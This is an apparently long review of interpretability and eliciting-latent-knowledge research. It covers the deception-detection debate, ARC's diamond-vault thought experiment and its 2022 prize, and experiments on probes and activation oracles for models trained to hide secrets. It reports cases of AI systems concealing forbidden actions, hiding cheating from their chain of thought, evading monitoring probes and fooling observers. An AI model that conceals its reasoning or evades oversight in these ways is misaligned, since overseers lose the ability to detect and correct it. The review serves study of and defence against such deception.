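Anthropic's interpretability team, once the best-known advocate of full understanding, used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved in a similar direction. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two priorities are detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

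DeepMind's researchers changed course partly because progress on the ambitious work disappointed them. Lindsey's first reasons concern rising demand. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

The other reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

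This undermines part of Segerie's case. In 2023 he could argue that reading the chain of thought was easier than studying activations, and DeepMind's shutdown investigation supported him. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, reading the chain of thought will miss more. Lindsey's argument shows that people need good tools for monitoring activations, but it doesn't show that they will have them.

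### Defenders of understanding

Many researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, Richard Ngo argued that looking for a research project's path to impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goals and agency) the only two parts of AI safety that are robustly good.

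Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo didn't deny that it could, but thought this would take luck. He wants an understanding that would let people know in advance that a method will work.

Nanda's team had partly anticipated Ngo's objection. They accept that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. Anthropic's success with Sonnet 4.5 offers some support to both sides. According to Nanda and colleagues, it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but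 not for reaching it.

Another critic argued in 2026 that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches, because researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but compete on practical tasks against people who skip that work. On this account, only projects that win on the task continue, even if a losing project taught people more about how models work. Over time, researchers come to define progress as better scores instead of better understanding.

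The critic's example was a recent tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers admit that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the tool might describe thoughts that aren't there. Such a tool could score well on tests without helping anyone understand the model, and might then mislead an investigator in an important case.

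This is a real danger, but practical tasks can involve understanding. In an auditing game, for example, the task is to discover a model's hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues also accept successful prediction as a proxy task. If researchers think they know why a model deceives people, they can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. The critic's argument is most convincing for early research that doesn't yet predict anything.

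Potts defends the ambitious project more directly. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. But in August 2025 he thought interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using its internals as far as the public knew.

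A month later, Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 came close to the success story Potts was missing. He had also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on behavioral tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

The most optimistic defender is Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He thinks researchers misread the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, a famous neuron in an early vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now believes it was detecting a V-shaped outline they share.

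IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports figures from Cammarata's preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron can respond in two opposite directions, which he calls poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he led at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 2% of neurons readable.

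In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considered this an important result but warned that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought Cammarata's standard for a single job was too loose. Some OpenAI staff were far more excited, including Dean Ball. He wrote in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that reliable interpretability could let developers reduce a model's tendency to deceive and monitor its thoughts while people use it, though he acknowledged that Cammarata might be wrong.

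Goodfire's follow-up study found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. This suggests that a model's predictions depend mostly on relatively few neurons at any moment, which would make models much easier to study. But testingthewaters notes that people wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. Prediction error is an average over many texts, and it would barely change if a model acted against its users once in a million conversations.

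### Does a tool have to catch a model that hides?

Most of the disagreement about detecting deception is about how reliable an interpretability tool has to be. Several existing tools can provide some additional evidence, but none is reliable against a model that is trying to hide. In the 2026 forum poll, 84% of voters expected deceptive AIs to be able to evade such tools.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. We have a probe that raises an alarm for 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm raises the probability of deception to

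0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%,

and silence lowers it to 2.3%. Now suppose that some deceptive models can hide, so that the probe is no more likely to raise an alarm for them than for honest models.

| Deceptive models that can hide | Probability of deception after an alarm | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 2.3% |
| Half | 49% | 6.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

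If half of them can hide, an alarm is still very informative, but the absence of one is only mildly reassuring. Nanda's team therefore tries to gather evidence about particular cases of misbehavior rather than prove that a model is safe. But companies usually want to know whether a model is safe to release, so they want to rely on the absence of an alarm.

Using several tools helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent tools that each miss 20% of deceptive models would together miss 0.8%, but if the same trick defeats all three, they would still miss 20%.

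Some critics believe that deception can in principle always evade detection, because a network could hide it as thoroughly as a good cipher hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that training produces a particular kind of network, so what is possible in some conceivable network may never arise in a trained one. This is a good answer to the claim that detection is impossible, but it doesn't show that today's tools can detect deception.

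Nanda thinks a model could hide from interpretability tools, but with great difficulty, because it gets little feedback on whether it has succeeded. He told Wiblin that he would find it harder to fool a good brain scan than someone reading his notebook over his shoulder. Interpretability could lose that advantage if developers trained models against their probes. In a similar case, OpenAI researchers trained a model to keep signs of cheating out of its chain of thought, and it continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it.

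An experiment could do much to settle the question. One team would give some models a hidden goal and leave others honest. It would teach some of the deceptive models how the auditors' tools work and train others to evade those tools. A second team would then try to identify the deceptive models, both with and without access to the models' internals. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement suggested a small version, in which researchers would warn a model about a particular questioning trick and see whether the trick still worked.

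If access to internals still helped a lot against models trained to evade the tools, critics would have to take auditing for deception much more seriously. If it helped only against models that knew about the tools but hadn't been trained to evade them, Nanda's position would look about right, and developers would need to be very careful never to train against their probes. If it didn't help in either case, companies should stop treating a clean scan as evidence of safety. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improved, because a weak model's failure to hide is little evidence that a stronger one would also fail.

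The critics mostly want interpretability research to continue. Segerie called the work commendable and thought some people should probably do it, and Nanda still leads a team that does. They and Potts would probably all agree that it deserves some effort, and none of them would release a dangerous model just because its activations looked fine. But Segerie wanted fewer people to go into the field in 2023, while Potts hoped to recruit more of his smartest colleagues.

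## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem and the objections to it

Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get an honest answer to a plain question about the world, a narrower goal than that of most interpretability research. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and explained it with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the camera

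An AI operates the locks, sensors and traps in a vault that holds a diamond. It relies on a predictor, a model that takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage that model would rate highly.

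People can't follow the more complicated plans, so they judge them by the camera footage. The footage would show a safe diamond if a plan trapped the thief, but also if it let the thief tape a picture of the diamond over the lens and leave with the real one.

Plans that fool the camera could be very rare and still be the ones the AI picks. Suppose they make up one plan in a million. Someone who tested 10,000 random plans would have about a 1% chance of seeing one, but an AI that searched ten million would find about ten. Those ten might also look unusually good, because putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera always makes the diamond look safe, while real security sometimes visibly fails.

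Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors didn't want to depend on them, partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors faster than the AI found ways around them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using information already inside the predictor. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent the picture over the lens somewhere in its computation. That information is the latent knowledge. A second output attached to the predictor, called the reporter, uses the same computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If its answers were honest, the AI could discard every plan that loses the diamond, and nobody would need to understand how the theft worked.

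### Two reporters with the same score

Training on cases where people are sure what happened could produce either of two reporters.

The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the room. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

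Suppose people label 10,000 training cases, all correctly, and the AI later finds a way to fool the camera:

| Is the diamond in the room? | Cases | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: it stays in plain view | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in plain view | 4,000 | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it and covers the lens with a picture | None in training | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

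Both reporters score 100% in training. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, makes small changes that reduce a model's errors. Neither reporter makes any, so the labels don't favor the translator, and adding more cases like the first two rows wouldn't change that.

Adding cases like the third row would make matters worse, because people would believe the footage and label them "yes", so training would penalize the translator for answering correctly. If 20 of the 10,000 cases were like this, the translator would score 99.8% and the simulator still 100%.

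Christiano and his co-authors thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator anyway, since the predictor has already inferred what happened. But they wanted a method that did not depend on luck.

### One counterexample is enough

ARC looks for such a method by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be very unlikely, but it must be possible. If the breaker finds one, the builder has to start again. A failure counts only if the model gives a plainly wrong answer despite internally representing what the question means and the correct answer.

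One of the builder's ideas is to get better labels by having a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. The translator answers correctly, but a reporter that imitates the observers does not.

The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would get a perfect score in training but would still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

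The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more science. But gradient descent may learn some things much more easily than anyone can explain them. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold could cost far less than training one that can also explain why. ARC wants a solution that costs only a little more than ordinary training, because developers might not use an expensive one.

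Other proposals try to favor the translator by penalizing some feature of the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. So the builder could train the reporter to minimize

errors + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If neither reporter makes errors, the simpler one wins for any positive λ.

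Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 100, whatever the predictor is like. If the predictor represents the world as ordinary objects, the translator might have a complexity of only 10. If the predictor represents it as atoms or physical fields, the translator has to define "diamond" in those terms, and its complexity might be 300. The penalty would then select the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that their physics example isn't very realistic, but they think other mismatches between a model's concepts and ours could have the same effect.

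Penalizing computation time seems more promising. The simulator has to work out a belief from the footage for every question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's existing computation. The breaker replies that the training cases may be easy to reason about. The simulator would then need only a fixed amount of computation, but the translator might have to check a huge number of parts in a very large predictor. ARC left open the possibility that harder training cases would solve this. They can't be too hard, however, because both reporters might get the answer wrong if it depended on an encrypted message that nobody could read.

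The builder can also exploit the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor may compute the theft before it computes everything the camera will show later. An honest reporter could then answer early, so a penalty for waiting would favor the honest reporter. To defeat this idea, the breaker imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter trained to hurry could answer "yes" at that point.

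Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains another proposal by comparing it to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. A translator who still produces a fluent translation is making it up. ARC could alter the predictor and distrust any reporter that kept answering as before. But a bad reporter could memorize what the original predictor looked like and give nonsense answers whenever it had changed.

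### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a strategy that ARC could defeat only with a new counterexample, and $50,000 for one that it could defeat only with a new idea.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. No proposal won a $50,000 prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

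To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described a new counterexample to each winning proposal, so winning did not mean that a proposal worked.

| Winning idea | Why it might favor honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI | The truth is useful information | The reporter sends the second AI coded messages through its answers to questions people can't check |
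| Require similar answers in similar situations | A simulator changes its answer abruptly once a thief is just fast enough to escape the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Compress the predictor's information before the reporter sees it | Compression could remove clues about what people will believe | The most efficient compression might itself work by simulating people |
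| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each reporter needs only a small update to stay honest | The predictor adds a new way of predicting, and the reporter simulates people for that part |

The last idea is close to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest.

ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches, and was surprised by how much they overlapped. The overlap may mean that people had found most of the available ideas, but many entrants had probably read the same report and had only a few weeks to respond, so they could easily have had similar ideas for that reason. ARC also judged every entry by its worst-case rule. The contest is therefore decent evidence that worst-case ELK is hard, but weak evidence about whether any of the proposals would work on a real model.

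It did help ARC find people. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, is now its vice president of research.

### Why so many people accepted the problem

People can reject every method in the report and still agree that the problem is real. The report doesn't claim that a solution exists, and in 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of one that works in the worst case.

ELK is also unusually precise for alignment theory. Given two possible reporters, the task is to find a way of training that produces the honest one. People can start on it without first deciding what human values are, how to define an agent, or which theory of rational choice is correct. Another research group, EleutherAI, took up the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* because it seemed to capture a core difficulty in alignment.

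An honest reporter would be useful for very different plans. A company could ask it about a model's behavior before release, and researchers could ask it whether an AI assistant had hidden a flaw in its work. Christiano and his co-authors thought that optimists about alignment already assume either that ELK will turn out to be easy or that developers can get by with weaker AI until it has helped solve ELK. They had spoken to nobody who both expected ELK to be a real problem in practice and thought it would be fine never to solve it.

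That is a good argument that ELK matters if it arises, but a weaker one for working on ELK now, because people who hold either assumption can leave it for later. The IAPS respondents, who rated ELK as important but were lukewarm about its tractability, may have reasoned similarly.

The report makes larger claims that are easier to doubt. It expresses hope that a worst-case solution would fit into a plan for giving AI a goal that is safe to pursue. It warns that even then, an AI might behave well in training and seize power later, though it expects methods for ELK to help with this danger. Some early readers were confused about whether solving ELK would solve alignment as a whole.

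### Concepts that outrun the reporter

Soares wrote that knowing how to make a highly capable system answer its operators truthfully would be an enormous advance. But he objected that ELK research didn't address the part of the problem he considers hardest, the sharp left turn.

He argued that an AI might gain many of its abilities by means other than gradient descent. People became far more capable through culture and writing, with little change to their genes, and an AI could similarly improve through what it learns or invents while working. Developers who planned to find bad behavior with a reporter and remove it by further training might not be able to do so fast enough.

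The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter. Soares imagined scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learn to read hunger and vision from the scans. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can't interpret its thoughts about topology. A reporter powerful enough to keep up would go through a sharp left turn too, and developers would have to keep it honest throughout.

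Christiano replied in the comments that ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to get a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. The reporter therefore doesn't have to decode an alien mind from scratch. He agreed that capabilities could also come from sources other than gradient descent, such as a model searching for plans internally or reasoning about how to think better. He thought some of these were real problems but none was a dealbreaker. In his view, a model that was aligned when it began to invent new ways of thinking would also try to keep those aligned.

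Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had been too vague. ARC wants examples of ways an AI might think that would make ELK hard, and Christiano asked for a specific computation in which the reporter would stop tracking the truth.

Another commenter thought this request missed the point, because stating the problem concretely might be the hard part. If so, a group that works only on difficulties it can describe will overlook the one that matters. Christiano answered that concrete examples need not be formal, and that even cryptographers with a good sense of danger spend most of their time on specific attacks. He thought that if a deeper pattern exists, people should be able to give an example of it.

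In its own contest, ARC had found something close to a concrete instance of Soares's worry about new concepts. Its counterexample to training a series of reporters was a predictor that adds a new way of predicting, which the old translator doesn't cover. This supports Christiano's view that people can state such worries precisely, but also Soares's view that small steps may not keep a reporter honest.

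Christiano's hope that an aligned model will stay aligned is harder to assess because it assumes success up to that point. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, ELK is much harder than ARC expected, but it would still be a real problem.

### Is the worst case the right target?

A proposal that produced an honest reporter for 95% of possible predictors would fail under ARC's rule, even though a company with nothing better would be glad to have it. One participant in the contest argued that ranking proposals by how much they reduce the risk would be more natural, and wondered what ARC would do if AGI were two years away and ARC still had no solution.

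Christiano and his co-authors had several reasons for being so strict. A method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterward, with little warning and no time to replace it. Researchers can also reject many proposals on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. And even if the search fails, the counterexamples show developers what to watch for.

These are good reasons for some people to study the worst case, but they don't show how common it is. A counterexample that depends on a very strange predictor also gives developers little practical guidance.

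In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which gives a rough idea of how much he thinks the worst case matters. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods could work in principle, although developers might still use them badly and lose control. He describes ARC's approach as a backup plan for cases where the methods fail.

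He also now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding of AI systems, with a bit of effort on fundamentally new methods. People who object to worst-case research as the field's main strategy would mostly agree with that.

### Does a model have an answer to give?

A more basic doubt is whether models have beliefs at all. If nothing inside a model corresponds to "the diamond is gone", there is no knowledge for a reporter to elicit.

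In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a language model generates the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If asked whether that is true, the same model might answer that it is a superstition. It seems to have the right information, but its task was to continue the text, and text about broken mirrors often continues with bad luck. This leaves open which answer the model "believes".

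Christiano and his co-authors admitted that they had no formal definition of knowledge, and offered signs of it instead. The question should be about something definite in the world. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably correlate with the true answer and improve the model's predictions. The vault example easily meets this last condition, because the predictor couldn't get the footage right without tracking the picture over the lens.

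They also limited ELK to questions with clear answers. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair. If someone asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago, the AI should still answer "yes" when nothing has happened and "no" when someone has secretly swapped the chair for a copy. It doesn't have to settle whether a chair is the same after someone has replaced every part, one at a time.

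This reply is convincing for the diamond and the chair, but less so for a model that learns mostly from text, which might predict what people write about a subject without needing to work out the truth. On some questions it may have several half-formed answers, or none. Researchers can partly test this in the laboratory, though results for today's models may not hold for much stronger ones.

Christiano and his co-authors worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's thinking doesn't divide into concepts people would recognize. The model might then hold the information about the diamond in a form that has no short translation. That would be a reason to doubt that ELK has a solution, but the model could still act on information it doesn't report.

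### From reporters to explanations

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center turned to the more general question of how to explain a neural network's behavior. It described one part of this, "formalizing the presumption of independence", as an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. An argument that uses it is called a heuristic argument. It gives an estimate rather than a proof, and someone who notices a connection between the two things can revise the estimate.

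Suppose a model does something dangerous only when three conditions hold inside it, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion.

Testing the model on a million random inputs would almost certainly not reveal the danger. But 100,000 inputs are enough to see each condition about 100 times, so researchers could estimate the three rates separately and multiply them. This estimate assumes the conditions are independent, and they might not be. If all three always occurred together, the danger would arise once in 1,000 inputs, a million times as often as estimated. A good heuristic argument therefore has to account for the important connections between the conditions.

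Explanations of this kind could help with the diamond without any reporter. In training, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in the room and the camera works. If it makes the same forecast in a new case, researchers could check whether the old explanation still accounts for it. When someone has covered the lens with a picture, the old explanation fails, and the system can raise an alarm. This method, known as mechanistic anomaly detection, avoids translating all of the model's concepts into human ones, but it might also raise an alarm in a new situation that is harmless.

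The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still far from being able to do this for a large model. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the research, the current goal is to produce estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from running a network on random samples. ARC reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on one family of mathematical problems, averages of random products. One of its researchers described progress in 2025 as the fastest since 2022.

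Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director and is spending his first six months mainly on this research. His post uses GPT-5.6 to show how far this research still has to go. Anyone can test how many simple math problems the model solves, but nobody can predict the result by analyzing how the model works. He thinks that if ARC could do that, it could also predict when a model would stop being reliable, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

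The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon, including the behavior of neural networks, has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior in the first place, which he thinks is less likely than not. Mathematicians have often explained surprising patterns that they found by hand, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can similarly find explanations for the patterns it produces.

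*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* criticizes the plan but includes a reason for hope. Someone could once have argued that ordinary training would never work, because a network has too little room to memorize that apples fall, pears fall and so on, and nothing in training determines when it should replace such facts with a theory. Training does work, so the search for explanations might too. The comparison shows that such objections aren't fatal, but not that a suitable method exists. Ordinary training also has the advantage that developers can easily measure whether the network's predictions are right.

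Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considers that an exceptional return for such a small group and thinks the AI safety community undervalues this type of work. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

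## Experiments on getting models to say what they know

ARC's vault was a thought experiment, but since 2022 researchers have tried to extract knowledge from real language models. The simplest method is to ask the model directly, perhaps with a cleverly worded prompt. Researchers have often struggled to get better results with more complicated methods.

### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the limits of human labels by using none. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, whatever people believe.

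Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It collects the model's activations on both and subtracts the average for each group, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then trains a probe to give the two texts probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that minimize

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

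The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving everything 50%. For example:

- *p*₊ = 0.9 and *p*₋ = 0.2 give a loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05.
- *p*₊ = 0.5 and *p*₋ = 0.5 give a loss of (0.5 − 0.5)² + 0.5² = 0.25.

The researchers tried CCS on six models and ten sets of questions with known answers. The baseline was the model's own answer, adjusted so that it chose both options equally often. One model had already trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and the baseline 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

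Nobody had hidden anything in these tests. To get closer to a case where something is hidden, the researchers put a series of wrong answers before each question, hoping that the model would go on to give more wrong answers. Most models ignored them. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result was encouraging for ELK, but it came from a single model.

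A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the same loss by tracking many things other than truth. Suppose a probe tracks an arbitrary yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. It gives *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe doesn't track truth.

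The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training would find them. They added "Banana" to the end of half their prompts about movie reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. In many of the 50 training runs, the probe had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

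Another of their experiments is more worrying for ELK. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. ARC's human simulator would behave very similarly.

The prompt was close to an instruction to agree with Alice. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically. But keeping track of what people believe will also help an advanced model, so a method that can't distinguish people's beliefs from the truth isn't much use for ELK.

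Later methods without labels have done better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, and reports matching or exceeding human supervision on various tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that such tests tend to leave out cases where another feature is more prominent than truth, where one answer is much more common than the other, or where the model can't answer at all. In the vault example, one answer could easily be much more common, since plans that fool the camera may be extremely rare.

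### Models with a quirk

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models that gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one of their 12 datasets, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

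The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles ELK, in which people can label only easy cases and have to trust the reporter on hard ones. In Alice's cases the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either.

They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one (known as AUROC). A probe that had learned Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The share of the gap it recovered was therefore

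(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%,

or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions together, which is how its inventors intended it to be used.

Mallen and colleagues provided good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. Their probes worked best on the middle layers, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the right answer. But the training didn't reward the models for making the right answer hard to find, so the results don't show how well probes would work on a model that was trying to hide it.

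### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

| Secret | How the model got it | What the auditor had to do |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Training on conversations that hint at the word without containing it | Name the word in one guess |
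| An extra instruction, such as "reply in Polish" | It decodes the instruction from its prompt | Describe the instruction in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Training on answers that suit only one gender | Choose between two options |

The baseline was an auditor that saw only the prompt and the model's response. When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the most successful methods didn't use the model's internals. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Methods of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the user's gender but mostly failed for the secret word.

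Tools that read activations also beat the baseline for the instruction and the user's gender, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it.

In an earlier draft, the activation tools looked much better at finding the secret word because the training data was so narrow that it left an obvious trace in the activations. The advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Other experiments with planted secrets could easily have the same problem.

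Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, further trained copies of models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor can ask one of these activation oracles, for example, what word the original model is hiding. The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions or the words just before an activation.

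The researchers tested the oracles on the same three types of secret. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. On the extra instruction, the oracles scored 59%, compared with 52%. On two of the three secrets, they matched or beat the best methods that used only text.

These are improvements, but at 21% the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and never learned to express uncertainty. An investigator who didn't already know the word would have trouble telling correct guesses from wrong ones.

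*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and infer its answer from that, revealing nothing that a reader of the text couldn't infer. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. Oracles for open models named facts such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. So oracles can extract some knowledge that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it.

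### Secrets that researchers didn't plant

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects, so researchers can study secrets that nobody created for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally true ones, so they evidently had at least some of the information. The researchers checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that doesn't censor these subjects.

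Each question was asked ten times. The smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts when asked normally, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them before this fine-tuning.

Simpler methods also worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. One was to first show the model 16 truthful answers to other questions. Another was to drop the chat format and have the model complete a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. No method eliminated all falsehoods. Some methods may work by disrupting concealment rather than encouraging honesty, since filling the conversation with random chat also helped.

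The false answers were surprisingly easy to detect. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The model judged its answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Probes took less compute and did about as well on one model, but worse on the other. Asking for a confession was much less reliable. The smaller model confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

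The success of simple methods agrees with an earlier comparison, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which found that general training against deception and prompts that encourage honesty did best. But Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the same methods might do worse on a secret that a model never reveals.

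### Turning activations into text

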